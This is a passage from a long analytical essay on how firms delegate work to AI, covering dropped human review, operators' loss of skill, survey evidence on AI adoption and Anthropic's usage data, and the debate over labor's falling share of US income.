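People are not independent checkers either. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment double-counted evidence they shared with the AI, and the researchers in the fact-checking study estimated that giving people the final say would make GPT-5.6 Sol less accurate. Neither study tested a second AI as the reviewer, so they don't show that one would do better. But they do show that an AI checker should be compared with a person who also makes mistakes, not with a perfect reviewer. A firm can make this comparison using the AI's own past errors, which Yin and colleagues suggest as sentinel tasks. If an AI checker approves most of the mistakes that customers later exposed, it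 probably shares the first system's blind spots.

### Losing the skill to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the third problem in 1983, in *Ironies of Automation*. The more reliable an automatic system is, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Yet firms keep operators to deal with those failures.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, turn this into a formula, which Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, restates and applies to five occupations. People work through a share h of cases and leave the rest to the AI, which fails in a fraction π of cases. They learn at a rate φ from the failures among the cases they work on, and their skill erodes at a rate γ on the cases they leave to the AI. Skill stays constant when φπh = γ(1 − h), which gives

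h_min = γ / (φπ + γ)

With the illustrative values φ = 1 and γ = 0.05, people must keep doing 20% of the work to maintain their current skill if the AI fails in 20% of cases. They must do 50% if it fails in 5% of cases and 83% if it fails in 1%. At that 1% failure rate, a firm that wanted to maintain its people's skill could give the AI only a sixth of the work.

Bauer's values give 75% for software development, assuming the AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% for radiology, assuming it fails 10% of the time. Bauer presents these inputs as orders of magnitude, not estimates.

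The formula depends on the strong assumption that people learn only from cases in which the AI fails. Bauer also calculates that if checking a correct answer teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, the figure for radiology drops from 92% to 67%. The change is far greater in the illustration with φ = 1 and γ = 0.05. People would need to do only 9% of the work instead of 83% at a 1% failure rate, and 8% at a 20% failure rate, so the AI's reliability would hardly affect how much work they need to do.

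Bauer thinks people learn little from checking correct answers, and cites a study of inexperienced mammogram readers whose share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This shows that wrong suggestions can mislead novices, but it doesn't show how much people learn from checking correct ones. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer presumably gets some practice regardless of which of them is right. The formula's direction is plausible, but its percentages are no basis for deciding how many people to employ.

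Researchers have begun to measure the loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at several centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI in other procedures and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period may have contributed to the decline. Other researchers have disputed that AI caused it, and the journal has published a correction that restores a variable missing from the analysis.

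Singh and colleagues cite two further studies. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library saved little time on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students an AI tutor with no safeguards against copying its answers. The students solved more problems while they had the tutor, but once it was taken away, they scored below classmates who had never used it. In both studies, people failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had. Together with the colonoscopy study, these findings make skill loss a reasonable worry, but none of the three studies examined people whose job was to approve an AI's decisions or followed people long enough to show whether the loss continues.

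### Who pays to keep people in practice?

A firm could keep its people skilled by having them work on some cases without AI, even though the AI would do those cases better or faster. Singh and colleagues ask when this is profitable. The firm gives up some output now, and later pays the more skilled worker higher wages, in return for better work when the AI fails. As AI becomes more reliable, it fails less often, so the firm invests less in this practice. According to the formula, people also need more practice to maintain their skills as AI becomes more reliable.

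In this version of the model, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who improve fastest and whose extra skill adds least to the wage bill. It wants them to be just good enough to take over. Once workers can move between employers, the firm may instead give the most practice to its best workers, because they value a job that makes them more employable. But the firm gains less from skill that workers can take elsewhere, so if workers care little about how much a job teaches them, it invests less in building skill than it would if nobody could leave.

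Junior staff may be affected most. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that they learn from the simple tasks firms hand to AI first, and that a firm could end up able to delegate work but unable to judge it. It recommends that firms reserve some tasks for people who are ready to learn from them. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but Matthew Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, which Catalini and colleagues cite, describes a similar problem. Trainee surgeons got less practice when hospitals used robots, and some had to learn in unofficial ways.

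Stanford researchers found a relative fall in young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations. This is evidence for at most the first half of the Missing Junior Loop, although Catalini and colleagues regard it as direct evidence of the loop. If AI caused the fall, fewer young people are now getting experience in those jobs, but a shortage of experts would appear only years later, and the employment figures can't show whether those who were hired are learning less. AI can also provide practice. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated cases to train people faster than traditional apprenticeships did, although they note that a firm could automate any task it could simulate perfectly.

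### When is it right to stop checking?

Firms drop some checks and people lose some skills simply because AI is good. In the earlier insurance example, once the AI's error rate is below 0.6%, a review costs more than it is worth, even to society. Claimants have little reason to object. An insurer wrongs 25 in every thousand claimants if its AI errs in 5% of claims and its handlers catch half of those errors, but only one in every thousand if its AI errs in 0.1% of claims and it employs no handlers.

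*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited effort among projects. If workers judge the AI's ability correctly, they put less effort into each project as the AI improves. They complete more projects and achieve more overall, partly because they check each one less. If they overestimate the AI, they may cut their effort so far that, over some range of AI ability, a better AI makes total results worse.

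A firm therefore needs to know the AI's error rate to decide well whether to stop checking. A developer's test results come from other people's cases, so they may not match an insurer's own error rate, and an insurer that has dismissed its handlers has also lost the people who would have noticed mistakes. It can still check a random sample of claims. If 500 sampled claims contain no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.6%. At $3 each, those checks cost $1,500. If its checkers miss half of the errors, it needs to check 1,000 claims for the same confidence. It would have to repeat the sampling whenever the AI or the mix of claims changed, but this would still cost far less than reviewing every claim.

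An insurer can also stop reviewing claims while keeping its staff's skills up. If the system breaks down after a storm, the insurer will need people who can settle claims without it, even if they would add nothing on an ordinary day. How many it needs depends on how long claimants can wait and whether another system could take over, as well as on the AI's usual error rate.

Sampling works much less well where decisions are few and mistakes are expensive. Suppose a wrong decision costs $1 million, and a thorough review costs $300 and catches half of the errors. Review pays for itself at any error rate above 0.06%. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below that, a firm would need about 5,000 decisions without an error. At 200 such decisions a year, that would take 25 years, and the firm would have replaced the AI many times by then.

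## How fast are firms adopting AI and letting it act without approval?

Firms can adopt AI, delegate work to it and drop human review at very different speeds. Adoption is the easiest to measure, and it is rising steadily. Most of what researchers know about delegation comes from one AI company's records of how customers use its products. Nobody has good data on how fast firms are dropping review.

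### Do 18% of firms use AI, or 69%?

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. A large US Census Bureau survey in late 2025 put the share of American businesses using AI much lower, at about 18%.

Part of the gap comes from how surveys define firms and AI use. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the last two weeks, and a two-person plumbing company counts as much as an airline. Weighting businesses by their number of employees raises the figure from 18% to 32%, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Yotzov and colleagues mostly questioned chief executives and finance chiefs on standing survey panels, most of them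 run by central banks. They didn't pay respondents, because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors. These executives know their firms well, but a firm whose finance chief answers a central bank's questions every month may also be better organised than most.

Other estimates are even further apart. Yotzov and colleagues cite figures ranging from 3% of US firms in 2019 to 88% of organisations in a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Growth explains only part of that range, since British estimates for 2023 to 2025 alone run from 9% to 49%. The speed of adoption is therefore easier to judge from a single survey that repeats the same question.

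The Census Bureau's survey comes closest to measuring how fast firms are adopting AI, because it goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In *AI and Employment* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok reports that the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%. On the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, or about 0.7 percentage points a month, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied. If that pace held, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029.

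Large firms are adopting AI faster than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charts the same survey by business size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The share was between 21% and 24% for firms with fewer than 50 employees.

The series broke again on October 19, 2026, when the Bureau followed an executive order and began asking businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported in December that more businesses answered that they did not know after the change. Figures collected since then may therefore understate adoption, and a dip in them would be weak evidence that firms are giving up on AI.

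### Widespread use, small effects

Most firms report that AI has changed very little. In the four-country survey, more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said the same of productivity. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% said it had made no difference, 2.3% said it had raised employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. The answers were much the same two years earlier, when only about 5% of firms used AI.

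A firm can count as an adopter while spending very little. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 US finance executives in the same winter for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). More than half of the companies had invested in AI, but the median planned investment for 2026 was $35,000. For a company with the median 118 employees, that is roughly $25 per employee per month, which might pay for a chatbot subscription but not for rebuilding a claims department.

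Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years. They predicted that it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Almost half of the predicted productivity gain therefore comes from employing fewer people, and the rest from producing more. Across the four economies, the predicted cut amounts to about 1.75 million jobs. This estimate excludes jobs at firms that do not exist yet, and any hiring that follows when higher productivity makes people richer. American employees who answered the same questions instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

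The forecasts deserve some caution, because executives also seem to overestimate what AI has already done, or at least count its gains early. The finance executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues thought AI had raised labor productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025. When the researchers calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and employment that the same executives attributed to AI, it was about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

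Baslandze and colleagues think the likely reason is that revenue takes time to reflect improvements. An insurer whose staff write better letters this year may not win customers until next year, and some improvements in quality may never show up in revenue. Executives may also overrate a tool's benefits because they have just paid for it. If the delay is real, revenue should catch up, and the executives did expect the calculated gains to roughly double in 2026. Until it does, a firm that relies on its managers' impressions to decide how much work to delegate may delegate too much.

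The gains were most closely associated with investing in AI to develop new products or reach customers more effectively, rather than to cut costs. This fits the idea that "so-so automation", which replaces staff with mediocre software, adds little to productivity. But a correlation in a single survey can't show that the motive caused the gains.

### What Claude's users hand over

Surveys of firms give little information about how much of the work AI does. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It classifies samples of users' conversations by how the person and the AI divided the work. In an automated conversation, the user hands Claude a task, such as translating a document, and gives little further input. In an augmented one, the user learns something, gets feedback or works through the task with Claude over several rounds.

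Anthropic (2026) compares conversations from three periods on Claude.ai, its chat website. "Directive" conversations are the automated ones with the least back-and-forth.

| Claude.ai conversations | Automated | Augmented | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

The automated share rose quickly and then partly fell back, for a net gain of four points over the ten months. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and a memory of past conversations, encouraged people to collaborate more with the model in the autumn. The company samples conversations rather than following the same people, so the mix of users may also have changed.

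Businesses delegate more when they connect their own software to an AI model through an API, which lets a program send requests without anyone typing into a chat window. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through its API was automated, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. By November, office and administrative work such as processing documents and managing email had grown by three percentage points to 13% of API use.

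Census research summarised in The Culled Criterion found that two thirds of firms that used AI mainly used it to augment tasks. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's data, which counts requests rather than firms. An insurer might have 200 people using a chatbot to polish their letters and one program sending 50,000 claims a day to a model. It could truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it mainly uses AI to augment its staff's work, even though nearly all of its requests are automated.

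Anthropic's report of June 2026 shows that delegation depends on the product, though it gives no new overall share. It compares Claude's chat and office tools with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. A classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. For instance, a blog post typically took 13 rounds with Claude in the chat tools but a single instruction in Claude Code. The difference was smaller but persisted when the same model did the work. A company that moves its staff from a chat window to an agent may therefore increase delegation without deciding to.

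Most delegated jobs are still short. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped or its user stepped in. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. The paper concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. If so, delegation could keep rising for some time even if AI stopped improving.

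All these figures describe the customers of one company, which sells AI and benefits if delegation looks normal. Its customers are also unusual, since about 30% of the 9,700 people in Anthropic's 2026 user survey worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. The records are still useful because they show what people did, which executives answering a survey may not know.

### An automated request can still have a reader

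The 77% doesn't measure the share of business decisions that AI makes alone, because Anthropic's records don't show what firms do with Claude's answers. Suppose the insurer's software sends Claude the file on a burst pipe and receives a draft refusal. The classifier counts this as automated because the records show one request, one answer and no discussion. The records would look the same whether a handler then spent ten minutes comparing the draft with the photographs or the software sent it to the claimant within a second.

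The automated share can also understate how many decisions take effect without review. A manager might spend an hour with Claude working out the fraud estimate above which an insurer refuses to pay. That conversation counts as augmentation because a person guided it throughout, but the insurer might then apply the threshold to 10,000 claims that nobody reads. The automated share is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of decisions that take effect without review.

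### Who lets agents act without approval?

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys, from July and August 2026, in which the technology publication VentureBeat asked about review more directly. VentureBeat asked whether organisations that run autonomous AI agents let any of them change live software or systems after passing automated tests, without human review. In July, 75% of respondents at these organisations said that theirs already did so or was building towards it within a year. In August, 56% said so.

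The August figure combines the 32% that already allowed it for specific low-risk agents or changes with the 24% that were still building. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

The 19-point fall in a month probably doesn't reflect a remarkable change of policy, because VentureBeat questioned a different, self-selected group of readers and panel members each time. The August group had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points. More of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases (53%, compared with 44% in July), but this does not explain the fall, because the share among those buyers dropped even further, from 88% to 61%. Plumb sees this as a meaningful shift among the organisations surveyed, but concedes that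 it may not extend to the wider market. Respondents' spending plans hardly changed, however. When asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most, 31% chose human review in July and 30% did in August.

The level in August is more informative than the change. Among the technology publication's readers who answered the survey, roughly a third of those whose organisations have agents said the agents can make some live changes that nobody reviews. The survey doesn't show how many changes this covers, so a company that exempts only spelling corrections on its website would count the same as one that exempts its pricing software. The surveys also cover only changes to software and systems, so they don't measure how many insurers let AI refuse claims or how many banks let it decline loans.

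To measure how fast firms are dropping human review, researchers would have to ask the same firms every year what fraction of their AI's decisions take effect before a person has looked at them. They would also need to know what each review involves, because an insurer like Cigna, whose doctors signed refusals in an average of 1.2 seconds each, could report that people review every one. No such survey covers the whole economy, so the evidence doesn't show whether firms in general are rapidly removing people from decisions or sensibly keeping them.

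### Software

Programmers have delegated more to AI than almost anyone else, and their tools record each step. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve every action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users can switch this off. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let Claude act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 past sessions do so in more than 40%.

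The experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who have used it only a few times. In Baum and Laux's terms, they have swapped a gate (approving actions beforehand) for a switch (stopping the system when needed). The interruptions are some evidence that they are still paying attention. However, people who still use a tool after 750 sessions are probably those it suits best, so newcomers may not all follow the same path.

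People can still check an AI agent's code when they don't approve each action. A programmer may let the agent work alone for twenty minutes and then read the result, and a colleague may read it again before the company adds it to its main program. The colleague's review matters more for customers, and AI has made it harder to keep up with by producing much more code to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

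The constant share of reversals is a good result, and better than many critics of AI-written code would have predicted. But with twice as many changes, it still means twice as many reversals. A firm that used to make 1,000 changes and reverse 20 would now make 2,000 in the same time and reverse 40. Reversals also include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. A developer may instead fix a mistake with another change, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. The study is therefore weaker evidence that reviewers kept up than that AI did not make the code obviously worse.

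More code has also not produced software at the same rate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra activity may be worthless, or split into smaller pieces. But a simple calculation shows that the gap could arise even if all of it were useful. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of producing a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and fixing. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and do everything else at the old speed, a release takes 64 + 36/2.8 ≈ 77 hours instead of 100. They can then produce 30% more releases. (The 36% is chosen to fit the result, so this shows only that the explanation is possible.)

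Anthropic's workforce may be the most extreme case anyone has measured. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. This kind of work grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, according to Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) Fortune article on the study, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

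The study also found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person, which gives firms a strong reason to remove approvals. In a ten-hour session, the agent works for two hours and waits for eight. A model that worked twice as fast would shorten the session to nine hours, while an agent that never had to wait would finish in two. As models get faster, buying a better one saves less time than letting the existing one act without approval. The actual saving from removing approvals would be smaller than in this example, because some of the waiting must be for instructions that only a person can give.

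In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Lorin Hochstein (2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The criticism is fair, because an idle agent costs almost nothing, unlike an idle factory, and an eight-hour wait does no harm if nobody needs the result before morning. Waiting hurts the firm only where a customer or competitor sets the pace, as in the earlier example of rival insurers that settle claims in a minute.

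### Why tasks go over to AI in blocks

A firm often gains little by automating one task in a series, because people then have to pass work to the AI and take it back. In an invented example, an insurer processes each claim in seven steps. Each step costs $1 if a person does it and $0.10 if AI does, and each handoff between the two costs $0.50 because someone has to prepare the file or work out what the AI did. Automating only the fourth step saves $0.90 but adds two handoffs costing $1, so the insurer loses $0.10 per claim. Automating the second through sixth steps saves $4.50 and still needs only two handoffs, for a net saving of $3.50.

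This slows delegation at first. An AI that reads photographs well is of little use to the insurer until it can also do the steps before and after. Once it can, the insurer may hand over five tasks at once, so a firm that seems to be doing little with AI may change suddenly. Most firms have apparently not reached that point. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a marketing publication that may overstate adoption, 57% of organisations used agents for work with several stages, but only 16% used them for processes that crossed teams or ran from end to end.

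Handoff costs also discourage human review. Suppose the insurer automates the second to the sixth steps but keeps a handler at the fourth as a check. It then saves $3.60 a claim in labor but pays for four handoffs instead of two, so its net saving is $1.60. Keeping the handler costs $1.90 a claim, of which $0.90 is the extra cost of the handler's work over the AI's and $1.00 is the two additional handoffs. The insurer will keep the check only if it prevents at least $1.90 of loss per claim. Handoff costs therefore protect jobs while AI can do only some of the steps, but they put the last person in the middle at risk once it can do nearly all of them.

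A longer chain also has more steps where errors can occur. If AI does each of the five steps correctly 98% of the time and the mistakes are independent, only about 90% of claims will have no mistakes. An insurer can reduce the cost of catching these mistakes by moving the check to the end, where a handler already takes the file back for the seventh step, so no extra handoff is needed. But by then the handler sees a finished refusal, which is harder to check.

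### What else holds firms back

Firms that have not invested in AI mostly give practical reasons. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 42% of these firms thought the technology too immature and 36% said their workforce was not yet trained to use it. The first reason may not last, given how fast the models improve, but training and reorganisation take longer. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often required reorganising jobs and workplaces around the AI. They described few layoffs but less hiring.

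This helps explain why surveys find so little effect on employment. A firm that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce, and an executive might reasonably report that AI has not yet changed the size of its workforce. It also suggests that part of the difficulty of integrating AI is the time it takes for people to leave and for managers to redesign jobs. The companies are all customers of the firm that interviewed them, so they may be more successful with AI than most.

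Firms also delegate more slowly where AI still fails. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Axios in January 2026 that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, and that human oversight is more valuable on those tasks. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) adds that this need for people could either hold back productivity gains or keep everyone employed. Newer models can handle much harder tasks than those of early 2026, but the pattern will probably persist because people tend to give better models harder work.

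Firms probably keep human review mainly because they fear paying for mistakes. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim still owes the money, even if an AI system wrote the refusal. Firms also have reason to doubt their own tests. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release said an agent or feature had passed testing and then failed in front of customers at least once in the past year.

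That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a company that released 100 features, each with a 1% chance of such a failure, would have a 63% chance of at least one. Still, one failure can cost a firm more than a year of reviewers' wages, and the people who approve a release know that someone will ask who approved it if it fails.

Customers can also object, as they did at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, and said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

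Klarna kept the assistant after its change of heart, which many commentators took as proof that replacing people with AI had failed. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the change. These are Klarna's own estimates, and it has an interest in looking efficient. If they are roughly right, Klarna delegated more work to AI while making it easier for dissatisfied customers to have a person look at their case.

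## What does labor's falling share of income show?

If enough firms replace workers with software, the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers, should fall. By one official measure, it is lower in the United States than at any time since 1947. Most of the fall happened before generative AI existed, though commentators often take it as a sign that AI is pushing people out of the economy. The amount firms pay people is also a poor guide to which decisions they let people make.

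### One economy, four labor shares

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates labor's share of income by dividing labor compensation in nonfarm businesses by the dollar value of their output. Its main series includes the self-employed, whose income is partly pay for work and partly a return on what they own, such as a plumber's van and tools. To separate the two, the BLS assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees. The Commerce Department publishes a different ratio, employees' pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income, which is all the income the country earns from production. That total includes the self-employed plumber's earnings, but the ratio counts none of them as pay.

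Both denominators also include money that goes to neither workers nor owners. Taxes on production and imports, such as sales taxes and tariffs, go to the government. Depreciation covers the wear on buildings, machines and software. Suppose an economy earns $100. Employees get $50, the self-employed get $8, of which $5 is pay for their work, and owners get $18 in profit, interest and rent. Taxes take $7 and depreciation takes $17.

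| Method | Labor share |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay, out of all income | 50% |
| Employees' pay plus $5 for the self-employed | 55% |
| The same, with taxes left out of the total | 59% |
| The same, with depreciation left out too | 72% |

Published figures do differ this much. In February 2026, Fortune reported that employees' pay and benefits had fallen from 58% of gross domestic income in 1980 to 51.4%. Another Fortune article that month reported a fall from 66.6% of gross domestic product in 1982 to 61.9%. Gross domestic income and gross domestic product are nearly equal, so the labels can't both be right. The higher figures probably leave depreciation out of the total, which would give about those percentages. Both versions show a decline, but comparing a number from one with a number from the other would be meaningless.

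### The record up to late 2026

Labor's share of income, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), fell from 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. It reached a record low of 52.8% the next quarter, according to the BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The highest reading in the chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, was 66.2%, in late 1960.

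The share fell again in the third quarter, from about 53.3% to about 52.9%. The BLS appears to have revised the second-quarter figure up from 52.8%. The 53.3% and 52.9% are estimates based on an index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, part of a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The index, which sets the share in 2017 to 100, fell from 94.4 in the second quarter to 93.7 in the third. The estimates convert these values to percentages using earlier data, in which an index value of 95.3 corresponded to a share of 53.8%.

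The Commerce Department's ratio attracted more attention because it fell below half. It measures employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic income and comes from the department's Table 1.11, whose contents appear in DBnomics' *Table 1.11. Percentage Shares of Gross Domestic Income*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) attributes the 49.6% figure to the department. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports the same drop below half, though its headline gives the total as gross domestic product. The annual share fell from 53.0% in 2021 to 50.9% in 2025, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. In 1929, the first year on record, it was 49.5%.

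Some of the latest drop in labor's share probably comes from a data revision. Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind* put compensation at $16.10 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or 51.0% of income of $31.57 trillion. TrendForce's *United States* (2026), a page of government data, puts compensation at $16.49 trillion in the third quarter. If that was 49.6% of income, income was $33.2 trillion, 5.3% more than six months earlier. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows income growing by only about 1.7% after inflation over those six months. Prices would have had to rise by 3.6% in half a year to explain the rest, and in the third quarter they rose at an annual rate of 2.7%. More likely, the bureau has since raised its estimate of income earlier in the year, which would mean the share was already below 51.0%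 in the first quarter.

Nothing in particular happens to an economy when labor's share of income crosses 50%. If the department later cut its estimate of third-quarter income by 0.8%, the share would be back at 50%.

### Pay and productivity

The labor share is total pay divided by the value of output. Dividing both by hours worked gives

labor share = (w / P) / (Y / H)

where w is hourly pay, P the price of a unit of output, and Y/H the output of an hour's work. The share falls whenever productivity grows faster than hourly pay, measured in the prices of what firms produce. It can therefore fall while pay rises.

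Over the latest year, productivity rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and the labor share fell by 1.6%, so hourly pay adjusted for output prices must have risen by about 0.5%. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% and labor cost per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

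Small gaps like this add up. If labor's share were still 63.9%, hourly pay would be about 21% higher for the same output. Workers might not have gained that much, because output might have grown more slowly if firms had paid more.

### Why would the share fall?

Automation is one explanation, since in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model it always moves income from labor to capital. A related explanation is that machines and software have become cheaper. Whether cheap capital lowers the labor share depends on how readily firms swap it for people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model,

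capital income / labor income = A · (r / w)^(1 − σ)

where r is the cost of capital, w the wage, and A a constant. If σ is exactly 1, firms respond to a fall in r by using just enough extra capital to leave the shares unchanged. Suppose labor starts with 60% of income and capital becomes half as expensive relative to labor. If σ is 1.25, labor's share falls to about 56%. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 68%, because firms buy few extra machines and pay less for the ones they have.

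Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, was about 1.25 and that cheaper equipment explained roughly half of the worldwide decline. Many other estimates put σ below 1, which would rule out this explanation for the economy as a whole. Automation could still lower labor's share, because it changes both what machines cost and which tasks they can do.

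The share can also fall without any firm changing how it works. Suppose one firm pays workers 70% of its income and another pays 40%. If the first has 90% of the market, labor's overall share is 67%. If the second grows until each has half, the overall share is 55%. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor et al., 2020) found that much of the US decline came from this kind of shift towards large firms with low labor shares. The decline was steeper in industries where a few firms had gained more of the sales. Those firms may have grown because they automated, so automation could still have contributed to the decline.

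A firm with few competitors can also raise its prices. If it pays $60 in wages to make goods that sell for $90, labor gets about 67%. If the price rises to $100, labor gets 60%, even though the workers do the same job for the same pay. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimated in *The Rise of Market Power* (2020) that American firms charged 21% more than the cost of making one more unit in 1980 and 61% more in 2016. The result depends on which expenses count as part of that cost, and other economists think the increase was much smaller.

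Phillips emphasises workers' bargaining position, which has worsened markedly in the past five years. A GDN Online report on the second-quarter figures also mentions weaker unions and well-paid factory jobs moving abroad. The effect of a weaker bargaining position is hard to separate from that of automation, because an employer who could buy a machine can use that possibility to resist a pay rise without ever buying it. Labor's share then falls because of automation, even though people still do all the work.

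Richard Audoly, who co-wrote a New York Federal Reserve study, told the Star-Telegram that labor's share seems to be falling across all industries. That counts against the idea that the share fell only because the economy shifted from factories, which used to pay a large part of their income to workers, to industries that never did.

### How much of the fall is accounting?

*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) argues that income that doesn't go to wages doesn't necessarily go to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, US wages and salaries rose by 68%. Taxes on production and imports rose by 87%, and rental income, which includes the rent that official statistics assume homeowners pay themselves, rose by 92%. Profits after tax rose by 113%, but dividends and interest rose by only 52%, because companies kept much of the money to invest.

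The point about taxes is good. The point about housing applies to the Commerce Department's ratio but can't explain the BLS decline, because the BLS measure of business output excludes the value of living in one's own home. The argument about dividends is the weakest. Profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders, who own a more valuable company as a result. On these figures, profits also grew much faster than wages.

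In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), economic forecaster Joel Prakken removes tariffs and sales taxes from the denominator of the labor share, because a business that collects them can't pay them to workers or owners. With that correction, the labor share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but did not fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. The unadjusted series kept falling because customs duties had surged.

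Prakken's data end just before the latest drop. The BLS index fell another 1.9% over the next two quarters, or about one percentage point of output. Taxes alone would have had to rise by nearly 2% of the sector's output in six months to cause this, an enormous increase. So the correction probably explains much of the decline up to early 2026, but not the decline since.

The treatment of the self-employed may also affect the measured decline. The BLS publishes a separate series for employees of nonfinancial corporations, which needs no assumption about what self-employed people earn for an hour's work. According to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector*, labor's share in that series fell by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.2% in the broader series.

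### Has AI lowered the share?

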